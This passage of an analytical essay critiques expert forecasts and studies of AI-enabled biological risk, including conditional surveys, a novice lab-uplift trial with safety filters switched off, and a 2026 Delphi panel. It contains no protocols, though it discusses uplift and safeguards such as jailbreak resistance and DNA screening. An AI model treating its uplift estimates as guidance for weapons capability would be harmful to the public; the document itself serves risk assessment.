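The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* charts a 95 percent confidence interval around the experts' median in each of six scenarios. The interval shows how far the median might have moved if the institute had drawn a different 46 people from the same pool. With 46 answers, a standard method puts the interval roughly between the 16th lowest and the 31st lowest, which leaves out the fifteen most optimistic people and the fifteen most pessimistic. The interval can therefore be narrow even when the experts disagree very widely. It also doesn't account for any bias in who chose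 to answer.

The institute later asked 77 other people almost the same question, except that it also covered outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Parry and colleagues report that the median was again 0.3 percent, but a quarter of the respondents gave 0.005 percent or less and another quarter gave 1 percent or more. Those two figures differ by a factor of 200, far more than the fivefold effect of the virology test. As in the Lugar Survey, the answers seem to have depended more on the respondent than on the question.

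Some of the disagreement concerns biology rather than AI. Righetti, another co-author of the survey, describes answers from what appears to be the same survey to a question about whether any known pathogen design could start an epidemic. The answers fell into two clusters among both experts and superforecasters, so the average may be a view that almost nobody holds. The question's wording also affected the answers. Some people who were more than 95 percent sure that such a design exists pointed to past pandemic strains, such as that of COVID-19, which would not necessarily spread widely again. Participants, especially the specialists, thought a human-caused epidemic was much less likely to kill more than 100 million people than the history of natural epidemics would suggest.

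### How baseline and conditional forecasts fit together

A conditional forecast gives the risk in those futures where the condition holds. By itself it reveals nothing about how likely the condition is. An expert can consistently hold that a certain test result would raise the risk fivefold and that AI will not achieve it for decades. The law of total probability connects the two beliefs. If E is the epidemic and C is the test result,

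P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + P(not C) × P(E | not C).

The baseline is thus an average of the risk with the result and the risk without it, weighted by how likely each case is. Take an expert whose answers are 0.3 and 1.5 percent, and who sees a 5 percent chance that AI will match the top team by early 2026. Her estimate for a future without the result must be

(0.3% − 0.05 × 1.5%) / 0.95 ≈ 0.24%.

By the same equation, her answers are consistent only if she thinks the result has at most a 20 percent chance of happening. At exactly 20 percent, futures with the result account for her entire baseline (0.20 × 1.5% = 0.3%), so she must believe there is no risk without it. Someone who expected AI to pass the test soon should already have had a higher baseline.

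Each expert's answers should satisfy this equation, but the medians of a group's answers may not. In the invented example below, three experts each give answers that satisfy the equation.

| | Chance of the result | Risk with it | Risk without it | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 5% | 4% | 0.11% | 0.3% |
| Second expert | 30% | 0.2% | 0.06% | 0.1% |
| Third expert | 60% | 1.5% | 0.25% | 1% |
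| Median | 30% | 1.5% | 0.11% | 0.3% |

Putting the medians into the equation gives a baseline of 0.53 percent, not 0.3, because no single expert holds all four median views. The example has the same headline medians as the real survey, 0.3 and 1.5 percent, which differ by a factor of five. But the three experts would multiply their own estimates by about 13, 2 and 1.5, so the typical expert here expects the risk to double. The survey's medians therefore do not establish that its typical participant expected a fivefold rise. To check this, one would calculate each participant's ratio and then take the median of the ratios.

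### A capability as cause and as sign

An expert can give perfectly consistent forecasts without claiming that the test result would cause the extra risk. AI could cause some of it by helping attackers who would otherwise fail. But if an expert expected the result in the 2030s, imagining it by early 2026 also meant assuming that AI was advancing much faster than she had thought. By 2028 such AI might also be able to plan an attack or find new pathogens, and her 1.5 percent may include the risk from those abilities.

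As with the invasion of Taiwan in the nuclear survey, a rise that partly reflects other changes does not show how much a policy would reduce the risk. An AI company that made its model refuse every question about virology would lower the risk from 1.5 to 0.3 percent only if the model's answers to such questions caused the whole increase. The thirteen scenarios also overlap, since a system that does well on one test will usually do well on others, so adding up the increases would count the same danger several times. An expert may also have allowed for benefits, such as faster vaccine development, in which case the harmful effect she expected was larger than the rise in her forecast.

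### The estimates for safeguards

The experts also considered two safeguards for the scenarios in which AI had enabled 10 or 50 percent of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. The first would require developers to keep the most advanced models proprietary, so that nobody can download them and remove their protections, and to defend them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. The second was a law in major economies requiring companies that make synthetic DNA and similar material to screen both orders and customers. With both in place, the median in the 50 percent scenario fell from 1.25 to 0.4 percent, which removes about nine tenths of the increase over the baseline.

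The 0.4 percent figure is for the influenza scenario, although summaries of the study often place it next to the 1.5 percent for the virology test. The safeguards would probably help in both cases, but the published medians do not show that they would bring 1.5 percent down to 0.4. The medians may also overstate what the safeguards would do by themselves, because if the major economies agreed to make screening compulsory, governments would probably be cooperating on other things too. For this reason, participants in the nuclear survey were told to ignore what a policy's adoption might signal about the wider world when judging its effect.

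The risk also depends on how well the measures work in practice. Screening an order means comparing the sequence with databases of regulated pathogens and, if something matches, checking that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (2026) reports that adoption of these checks remains limited, largely because of their cost. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* reports that Britain, the United States, New Zealand and the European Union have put forward guidance or legislation on screening, but warns that current software can miss dangerous orders because it looks for known sequences. The experts' low figure is best read as a forecast for a world with effective screening and closed models. The measures would reduce the risk less if screening were required by law but poorly enforced,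 or if only some AI companies adopted safeguards.

### A result expected after 2030

Most of the experts expected AI to reach the scenarios' capabilities between 2030 and 2040, and the median respondent expected the virology result after 2030. SecureBio and the institute then ran the comparison with the five teams and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. The institute thinks AI had probably also met another of the thirteen conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

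On the full test o3 scored 43.8 percent, about twice the virologists' average, and it beat 94 percent of them on questions in their own specialities. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen 2025) compared 27 models on eight sets of questions and found that the best score on the text-only part of the virology test had more than quadrupled since late 2022. According to SecureBio, the first model to outscore its virologists dates from February 2024, ten months before the survey began. The participants were therefore wrong about what models could already do, as well as about future progress. Their error about existing models is partly excusable, because SecureBio did not publish its results until April 2025.

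The error casts more doubt on their forecasts of AI progress than on their estimates of its consequences. Estimating when AI will pass a test requires knowledge of AI, which few biologists have, and superforecasters had already underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament. Estimating what would follow requires knowledge of laboratories, pathogens and the people who might misuse them. A conditional question separates the two, so a biologist who is bad at forecasting AI progress can still give a useful answer about its consequences. The separation is incomplete because she still has to picture what kind of AI would pass the test, and someone who expects that to happen in 2032 may picture a much more capable system than o3.

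### Whether the baseline should now be 1.5 percent

TIME reported the study under a headline stating that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely. That claim rests on forecasts the experts made in advance for a condition that has since been met. An ideal reasoner who learns only that the condition holds would adopt the conditional forecast as the new baseline. An expert who keeps the old figure has to explain why the result matters less now than it did when it was hypothetical. People often dismiss a test once a machine passes it, and writing forecasts down beforehand guards against that.

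Later evidence about knowledge work is consistent with this. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that LLMs can enable people with little training in biology to perform at or above expert level on tasks done at a computer.

But the experts did learn that an AI system could pass this test in 2025, five years earlier than they had expected. Either AI was more powerful than they had believed, or the test was easier for AI than they had believed and therefore a weaker sign of danger. The first explanation supports raising the baseline to 1.5 percent, and the second supports a smaller change. An expert who gives the two explanations equal weight, and would return to 0.3 percent under the second, arrives at 0.9 percent.

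A second objection is that access to information is only one step in causing an epidemic, as *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued before the o3 result. Someone must also obtain materials, carry out the work by hand and avoid arrest. This is a sound reason not to infer the risk directly from a test score. It is a weaker objection to the survey, because the experts presumably knew about the other steps when they answered 1.5 percent.

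The strongest evidence against the higher baseline comes from the institute's own later survey. It began after August 2025, months after SecureBio had published the o3 virology result, and asked about the same year. If specialists had updated as the first panel said it would, the median should have been near 1.5 percent. It was 0.3 percent, and it fell to 0.2 percent when respondents learned that LLMs had not measurably helped novices in a laboratory trial. These were different people, and some may not have known about the virology result. Others may have allowed for safeguards that AI companies had introduced in the meantime. People may also overestimate how much news would change their minds.

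The later panel may be wrong, but its median shows that 1.5 percent is not the current view of experts in general, though the headline might suggest it is. If one accepts the first panel's reasoning, a rise above the original 0.3 percent is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

If 2028 passes without a human-caused epidemic, that would be weak evidence, like the quiet decade after the Lugar Survey. It would favour a risk of 0.3 percent over 1.5 percent by only about 1.01 to 1. The institute told TIME that it planned to question the original participants again, which would reveal more, though only about their consistency. Each gave a baseline forecast and a forecast for a world in which AI passes the test, so their new answers would show who had updated as they said they would, and those who had not could explain why.

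## Forecasts checked against a laboratory trial

Nobody can yet score the surveys' forecasts of epidemics and nuclear war. In 2025, however, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists to predict a result they would learn within months. Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do in biology, had run an experiment that summer to test whether LLMs help beginners with the laboratory skills needed to make a virus. The median forecaster expected LLMs to raise the success rate from 12 to 27 percent. The actual rates were 6.6 percent without LLMs and 5.2 percent with them.

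### The trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied biological subjects, but none had more than two weeks of practice in the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could use only the internet and 77 to a group that could also use the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone had first taken a four-hour course in using LLMs.

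The organisers told participants what to achieve but not how. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, joining pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. These represent the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, although participants did them as separate exercises. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. Before the work began, the team registered its main measure, the share of people who completed all three tasks, so that it could not switch to a more striking one after seeing the results.

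Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without. If the models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur by chance about three times in four.

The LLM group did better on some tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that 69 percent of the LLM group succeeded in growing cells, against 55 percent of the comparison group. The rates were 18 against 12 percent for producing the virus, but 16 against 18 percent for joining DNA. None of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the LLM group's advantage in growing cells was significant, at 80 against 63 percent, but Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, which weakens this evidence. When they divided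 the tasks into smaller steps, the share of participants who reached each step was higher in the LLM group for 21 of the 22 steps.

Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that LLMs multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, a moderate hindrance, to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it carries less weight than the measure they had registered.

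### What the null result rules out

The trial had only nine successes, so its estimate of the models' effect is imprecise. On the main measure, the success rate with LLMs was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The models could have cut success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a rise to about 17 percent. By a standard formula, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to detect a true doubling four times out of five.

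But the trial does rule out the effect its designers expected. They chose the number of participants assuming that 19 percent would succeed without LLMs and 40 percent with them, a gain of 21 percentage points. In the observed results, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 10 points in favour of the internet group to about 7 points in favour of the LLM group. It is therefore fair to conclude that the models of mid-2025 did not help beginners much with the whole sequence in eight weeks, though they may have helped a little.

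### What the forecasters predicted

The institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before they knew the outcome. The table gives the median forecasts that Parry and colleagues report. The last two columns are calculated from those medians, so they only approximate what a typical member of each group expected. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

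| | Internet only | With LLMs | Gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8 |

The forecasters' main error was overestimating how much the models would help. Their median forecast for the internet group may have been about right. If the true success rate were 12 percent, a group of 76 would have five or fewer successes about 9 percent of the time. The forecast of 27 percent for the LLM group was too high. At that rate, a group of 77 would have four or fewer successes less than once in a million trials. Even at the superforecasters' 16 percent, this would happen only about once in 250 trials.

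The superforecasters came closest to the actual rates and the virologists were furthest away. Parry and colleagues call this order robust, which is too strong. The difference between the virologists and everyone else had a P value of 0.065 for the LLM group and 0.179 for the internet group. For superforecasters against all the specialists, the values were 0.239 and 0.727. All four are above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers also repeatedly drew random samples from their forecasters, and the same order appeared in more than 75 percent of the samples, which leaves a fair chance that other forecasters would have finished in a different order. They accept that a single noisy result cannot settle whether forecasting skill is worth more than knowledge of the field.

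The ranking of the groups also depends on the measure. The virologists greatly overestimated how many beginners would succeed, but they expected LLMs to multiply the success rate by only about 1.3, close to the 1.4 that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task. The superforecasters expected the rate to double. Their answers are the better guide here to how capable an untrained person is, but there is some reason to prefer the virologists' answers on the proportional effect of AI.

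The superforecasters may also have looked accurate because they tend to give low numbers and the true numbers were low. In earlier surveys, they usually gave lower probabilities of disaster than specialists did. The two success rates hardly count as separate tests, since they came from the same experiment with the same difficult tasks.

Virologists may have overestimated the participants because the beginners they know learn from a supervisor, whereas the participants had no teacher. The trial's designers made a similar mistake even after pilot tests, assuming that 86 percent of people with LLMs would manage the DNA task, when 16 percent did. Hong and colleagues point to other research in which forecasters overestimated the effects of social science experiments, so the error may have little to do with biology or AI.

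### From laboratory success to the risk of an epidemic

Participants also answered questions about what the trial implied about danger outside the laboratory. They first estimated the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They then imagined that someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models, and forecast the risk again for several possible results. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 saw the real result and one another's forecasts, and answered again.

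The first median forecast was 0.3 percent. It rose to 0.7 percent if a repeat of the trial found that 25 percent of the LLM group and 5 percent of the internet group succeeded. It was 1.3 percent if half of the participants succeeded and 0.3 percent if 5 percent did.

These three answers lie almost on a straight line, with a risk of about 0.2 percent plus 0.02 percentage points for every percentage point of beginners who succeed. Taken literally, the line implies that a risk of about 0.2 percent would remain even if no beginner succeeded, presumably from laboratory accidents and attackers who already have the skills. It also implies that a tenfold rise in beginners' success, from 5 to 50 percent, would make an outbreak only about four times as likely, which is reasonable because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

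The first survey's other answers do not fit this line. The median forecaster expected 27 percent of the LLM group to succeed in 2025, which on the line corresponds to a risk of more than 0.7 percent, but the median risk forecast was 0.3 percent. The two medians may come from different people. Forecasters may also have started from their baseline and raised it for any alarming result, without considering whether they already expected it. This would also explain why the earlier panel's forecast of 1.5 percent did not become the new baseline once an AI system had passed the virology test.

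After seeing the trial's results, 26 people lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Estimates of how many beginners could make a virus from start to finish fell by much more. This makes sense, because the results are direct evidence of what beginners can do but only indirect evidence of how often anyone causes an epidemic. The 30 who kept their estimate also had a good argument, because the trial tested models from 2025 and the question was about 2028.

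The forecasts for the imagined results of a repeat trial were also much closer together in the second survey. Parry and colleagues suggest that learning the real result and seeing other people's predictions built consensus. The 2015 Delphi panel had also seen the group's answers and still disagreed widely, so the real result may have made the difference here. Conformity is another possible cause. The institute could have tested the two explanations separately by showing half of the forecasters only the trial result.

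The trial tested only the predictions about laboratory work. The forecasts of an outbreak remain unchecked, and accuracy about laboratory work is little evidence of accuracy about outbreaks. The institute ranked everyone on 12 questions about the trial whose answers it knew. The best 15 forecasters, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, had put the risk of an outbreak at 0.18 percent, not far below the median for everyone. A quarter of these 15 gave 0.01 percent or less and another quarter gave about 0.7 percent or more, so people who had predicted the trial well still disagreed about the risk by a factor of 70.

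The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants did not have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory or join the steps into one project, and they worked with nothing dangerous. In other ways they were worse off than an attacker, because they had only eight weeks, could not study at home and could not ask anyone for help. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI in the real world. The author also stresses that this trial covered only beginners. It does not show whether AI helps a team of experts design something new, which is harder to study.

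### Whether the trial is out of date

According to METR, four new frontier models came out during the eight-week trial, and participants received GPT-5 only after more than half of the sessions were over. SecureBio has since tested an unreleased OpenAI model that scored 52 percent on its virology test, compared with 43.8 percent for o3, and outscored every human expert who had taken the test.

A higher test score does not by itself show that a beginner would now do better, since the LLM group failed even with o3, which had already outscored most virologists. The case for discounting the trial depends on why the group failed. One explanation is that laboratory work relies on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and cannot easily get from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, which fits this explanation, and people who used the models more were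 no more successful at growing cells. The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Joe Torres, the trial's senior author at Active Site, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often quickly produced plausible but wrong answers.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found strong evidence of bad advice from the models. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they read participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks, concentrating on the DNA task. Before doing any work by hand, participants had to solve a planning problem that could be done entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the LLM group as choosing the right materials, but many of them had asked for several options and then used the wrong ones. The researchers found that only 29 had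 a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the manual stage was therefore about 41 percent, rather than the 21 percent based on the original count.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly worded questions better. If all 60 people who requested materials had followed a correct plan and succeeded at the same 41 percent rate, about 25 of the 77, or 32 percent, would have completed the DNA task, twice as many as did. This estimate is optimistic because the people who found a correct plan in 2025 were probably more able than the rest.

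Even if better planning had led everyone in the LLM group to join the DNA correctly, no more than 18 percent could have completed all three tasks, because only 18 percent produced the virus. That would still be almost three times the internet group's rate. The forecasters who lowered their 2028 estimates after the trial were partly responding to errors that newer models no longer make, so they now have a reason to reverse some of that change.

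The need for tacit knowledge may also protect less than many people assume. More than half of the internet group taught themselves to grow cells, a skill that specialists had thought people learn from a mentor. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) warn biosecurity specialists against relying on inexperience to stop attackers.

Other studies of uplift reach different conclusions, largely because they measure different things. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus. It also found that beginners with an LLM can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The first result concerns planning, and the second does not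 show uplift unless similar people fail without a model. A few people in Active Site's internet group succeeded without one.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the February 2026 study of work done at a computer, ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions over two months. Hindustan Times reports that novices with LLMs scored 28 percent on the virology test, above the experts' 22 percent, while the latest models scored between 55 and 61 percent on their own. The gap between the novices and the models alone may be partly due to the latter being newer, but it also suggests that novices fail to get the best answers their models can give.

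AI developers' own studies have mostly tested plans on paper. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Amazon researchers, compared plans that non-experts wrote using an AI model with plans written using ordinary internet search. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written each one, and the study confirmed a material gain only for radiological weapons. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither of two models gave beginners material help in biology. It compared ten people using one model with ten using the other but had no group working without a model, so it could not measure uplift over the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, advises against comparing uplift figures from such different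 kinds of study.

Repeating the Active Site trial with current models would be far more informative than another plan-writing exercise. Active Site has committed to repeating the study but had not published a second trial by early December 2026. In its post, METR proposes running such trials about every six months to check whether the quicker tests that companies run on each new model are still informative. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many of the questions in those tests no longer reveal much about new models. The first trial cost $1.9 million, which METR considers affordable, and took four people more than a year. METR sees the shortage of people able to run such studies as the greater obstacle.

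After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters predicted that if the trial were repeated, 7 percent of the LLM group would succeed in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. Half of their forecasts for 2026 lay between 6 and 7.5 percent, a range about as wide as the 1.3 points that one extra success among 77 people would add. Their forecasts for 2025 were far too high, and they may have then moved too close to the actual result. Earlier panels underestimated AI progress, and the 2026 models give better advice, which is a reason to expect a rise of more than two points.

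## The 2026 Delphi study of 272 AI experts

In June 2026 the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, which studies progress in computing, published estimates from 272 specialists in AI risk. On current trends, the panel put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks by 2030 at 21 percent. The category included ordinary hacking, and a large enough financial loss could count as a catastrophe even if nobody died. Some news reports nevertheless connected the 21 percent figure with deadly pathogens and millions of deaths.

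### The panel

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describe a Delphi study with rounds in September, October and November 2025. Participants needed either two years' experience in a relevant job, such as one at an AI laboratory or a policy institute, or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They came from 37 countries, though 79 percent were from Europe or North America. Of these participants, 214 completed all three rounds.

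The team invited 826 people, either directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them completed the survey. The others, perhaps 40 percent of the panel, volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

The study covered 24 kinds of risk, from toxic content to weapons. Experts estimated harm only for the risks they said they knew about, so the number of respondents ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for the lack of transparency in AI systems. It was 84 for weapons and cyberattacks, so the 21 percent figure comes from at most 84 of the 272 experts.

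### Five levels of harm

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The scale described each level in ten areas, three of which appear below.

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| Minor | Severe injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
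| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy |

In the study, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation.

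Experts estimated the probability of catastrophe under two scenarios. In the first, governments and organisations take no new measures against AI risks. In the second, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce them. The mean probability of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks was 21 percent in the first scenario and 12 percent in the second. For dangerous capabilities, a category that includes AI systems able to deceive people, hack or design weapons, it was 21.5 and 12 percent. Of the 24 risks, 18 had a mean probability of at least 10 percent in the first scenario, and none fell below 5 percent in the second.

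The second scenario did not specify any measures, so each expert may have imagined a different set. Average severity fell by a similar amount for every risk, between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale, which suggests that many experts lowered all their ratings by about the same amount. One panellist wondered whether others had just picked a round number.

The format may also have raised the estimates. People who divide points among several boxes tend to put something in each. Someone with no idea who divided them evenly would give catastrophe 20 percent. This may help explain why even exposure to toxic content received an estimate of 5 percent or more.

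### Why 21 percent is not the chance of a WMD attack

The category covers the use of AI to write malware, to build or improve weapons, and to cause mass harm with them. The weapons include autonomous weapons, high explosives, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody asked the experts for separate estimates for cyberattacks and each type of weapon. A government would respond very differently to a risk that came mostly from cyberattacks than to one that came mostly from other weapons, but the total could be the same. If the two risks were independent, a 19 percent chance of a catastrophe from cyberattacks and a 2.5 percent chance from all other weapons would give a total of 21 percent, and so would 5 percent from cyberattacks and 17 percent from other weapons.

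Cyberattacks seem to account for much of the total. In an interview with Burnham, published as *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, one of the study's leaders, attributed the high rating mainly to AI's skill at coding and hacking. Saeri and colleagues print five comments by panellists on this category, chosen partly to represent common views. Four are about hacking, and the fifth mentions biology and chemistry only in passing.

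One expert commented that cyberattacks involving AI already far exceed a catastrophic level of "$20b per year". The scale has no such level, but $20 billion a year for five years is $100 billion, so this expert was evidently adding up losses over the whole period. That is a reasonable reading, since the question asked about harm over five years. Experts who read it this way can expect a catastrophe even if no single attack is disastrous. If ten of the 84 experts read it this way and put all their points on the top level, they would have contributed 12 of the 21 percentage points.

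The published figures suggest that some answers were very high. The 95 percent confidence interval for the mean runs from 15.1 to 27.5 percent. With 84 answers, an interval that wide implies a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. Because no answer can be below zero, a spread that large around a mean of 21 percent requires many low answers and a minority of very high ones. The nuclear and biosecurity surveys reported medians, and the median here was probably well below 21 percent.

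Financial losses can reach the top level far more easily than deaths can. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and five years at that rate would total more than $100 billion. Much of this was fraud, which the Delphi study treated as a separate risk, and not all of it involved AI. The institute also asked its own panel of AI experts how likely AI disasters are by 2050. The median estimate was 62 percent for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, it was 1 percent if AI progresses slowly and 5 percent if it progresses rapidly. Forecasters expected the smaller events to come mostly from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, and ranked deliberate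 use of AI as a weapon lower.

In other ways, the Delphi category is too narrow to measure the risk of a WMD attack. It leaves out attacks carried out without AI. An epidemic that killed 200,000 people would also fall below the threshold for deaths, although it might meet the financial one.

### How press accounts changed the figure

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens by giving a one-in-five chance that AI will acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do mass harm "that could kill millions". The panel estimated the chance that such capabilities would lead to a catastrophe, not the chance that AI would gain them, and a catastrophe might involve no deaths. The article gives the full definition further down, but its first sentence mentions only the deaths.

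Three days earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had cited the same study in a story about AI leaders' private fear of an engineered pathogen. It gives the 12 percent figures and adds that the chances exceed 20 percent without mitigation. It also correctly notes that the top-ranked category includes help with chemical or biological weapons. But that category also includes help with hacking, and the panel gave no separate estimate for pathogens.

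The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) misreported the probability as the share of scientists, one in five, who think AI could develop dangerous capabilities. If every expert had answered 21 percent, they would all have thought a catastrophe possible but unlikely. CFO Dive understated the estimates, giving "rogue or weaponized" AI a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm. Eighteen risks had estimates of at least 10 percent, and those for weapons and dangerous capabilities were about twice that.

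The researchers defined catastrophe properly in their announcements, but they also made these mistakes easy to make by giving a single percentage for malware, nerve agents and nuclear bombs. Readers will usually apply such a figure to the most frightening of the three.

### What AI specialists know about weapons

The 84 experts on weapons and cyberattacks and the 120 on dangerous capabilities self-reported their expertise. Saeri and colleagues do not report how many specialized in biological or nuclear weapons, so the 84 could include dozens of these specialists or none. The participants listed in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* include risk managers from financial firms, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, professors and government policymakers. Nine participants worked at frontier AI companies and 12 in government.

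A panel of AI experts is well qualified to judge how quickly AI is getting better at hacking and how easily users can get around a model's safeguards. It might also have foreseen the virology result that most of the biologists surveyed in 2025 did not expect until after 2030. But AI experts have no special knowledge of how hard it is to grow a pathogen or obtain material for a nuclear bomb, or of who would want to do either. The 2025 biosecurity panel's median estimate for a human-caused epidemic was 0.3 percent a year, or about 1.5 percent over five years. Unless the AI experts were far more pessimistic about biology, most of their 21 percent must come from other causes.

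The Delphi rounds could have filled some of these gaps if a few weapons specialists had explained their reasoning to the others. Between rounds, experts saw charts of the panel's answers and one another's anonymous comments, with summaries written by an AI model. Saeri and colleagues do not report how far the estimates of catastrophe moved between rounds, but they have published their data, so other researchers can look for this. The comments show that at least one person raised some estimates of harm after reading other people's arguments, while another wrote "I stand by my prior estimates". The survey form also filled in people's earlier answers, which made it easy to leave them unchanged. At the end the experts still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, as the bioweapons panel of 2015 had.

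### Why the risks should not be added together

With 18 risks at 10 percent or more, it is tempting to calculate an overall risk. Simple addition gives at least 180 percent, which is impossible. Treating 18 risks of 10 percent as independent gives

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

In a press release on GlobeNewswire (2026), the researchers rightly warned against any such total, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may affect one another. If competition led a company to release a model that then helped someone start an epidemic, the same deaths could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, weapons and governance failure. For the same reason, the 21 and 21.5 percent figures are not separate warnings about biological weapons.

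The figures do, however, set a minimum for the chance of at least one catastrophe. As in the Lugar Survey, that minimum is the largest single risk, so anyone who accepts the panel's estimates should put the chance at 21.5 percent or more. In the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), Michael Noetel, another of the study's leaders, speaks of "at least a 10 per cent chance". This is correct, but the panel's estimates imply a higher minimum.

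### The comparison with nuclear power and aviation

Neil Thompson, the director of MIT FutureTech, said in the press release that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat risks of this size as intolerable. The paper makes a similar claim about risk management in general, but the two documents it cites are American guidelines on dams. Elsewhere, it describes 10 percent as a convenient reference level and "not an objective threshold".

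The numbers support Thompson less than they first seem to, because the panel judged the use of AI throughout the world, while the American nuclear safety goal applies to a single reactor. Regulators aim for no more than one accident that damages a reactor's core in every 10,000 years of operation, or 0.01 percent a year. A 10 percent risk over five years is about 2.1 percent a year, which is about 200 times higher. But if each of the world's roughly 440 reactors exactly met the goal, the chance of core damage somewhere within five years would be about 20 percent.

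Most such accidents would not be catastrophes, but Chernobyl and Fukushima were by the study's definition. The Japanese government puts the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at well over $100 billion, and Belarus alone has estimated its losses from Chernobyl at $235 billion. Two catastrophes in about 70 years of nuclear power is a rate of nearly 3 percent a year, or 13 percent over five years. Governments tightened safety rules after both accidents, and Germany eventually closed its reactors, but most countries with nuclear power kept it.

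Aviation is an even looser comparison, because its best-known limit, about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, is for faults in an aircraft rather than deliberate misuse, which is what the panel's weapons category covers. The closest equivalent in aviation is the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed almost 3,000 people and by most estimates cost more than $100 billion.

Thompson's comparison is much stronger for deaths, since no accident in either industry has killed close to a million people. Even a 1 percent chance of a million deaths within five years would mean 2,000 expected deaths a year, and no regulator would accept that from a reactor. The researchers would need an estimate for deaths alone to make this argument, but they did not ask for one.

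## The 2026 Asilomar conference and other meetings of experts

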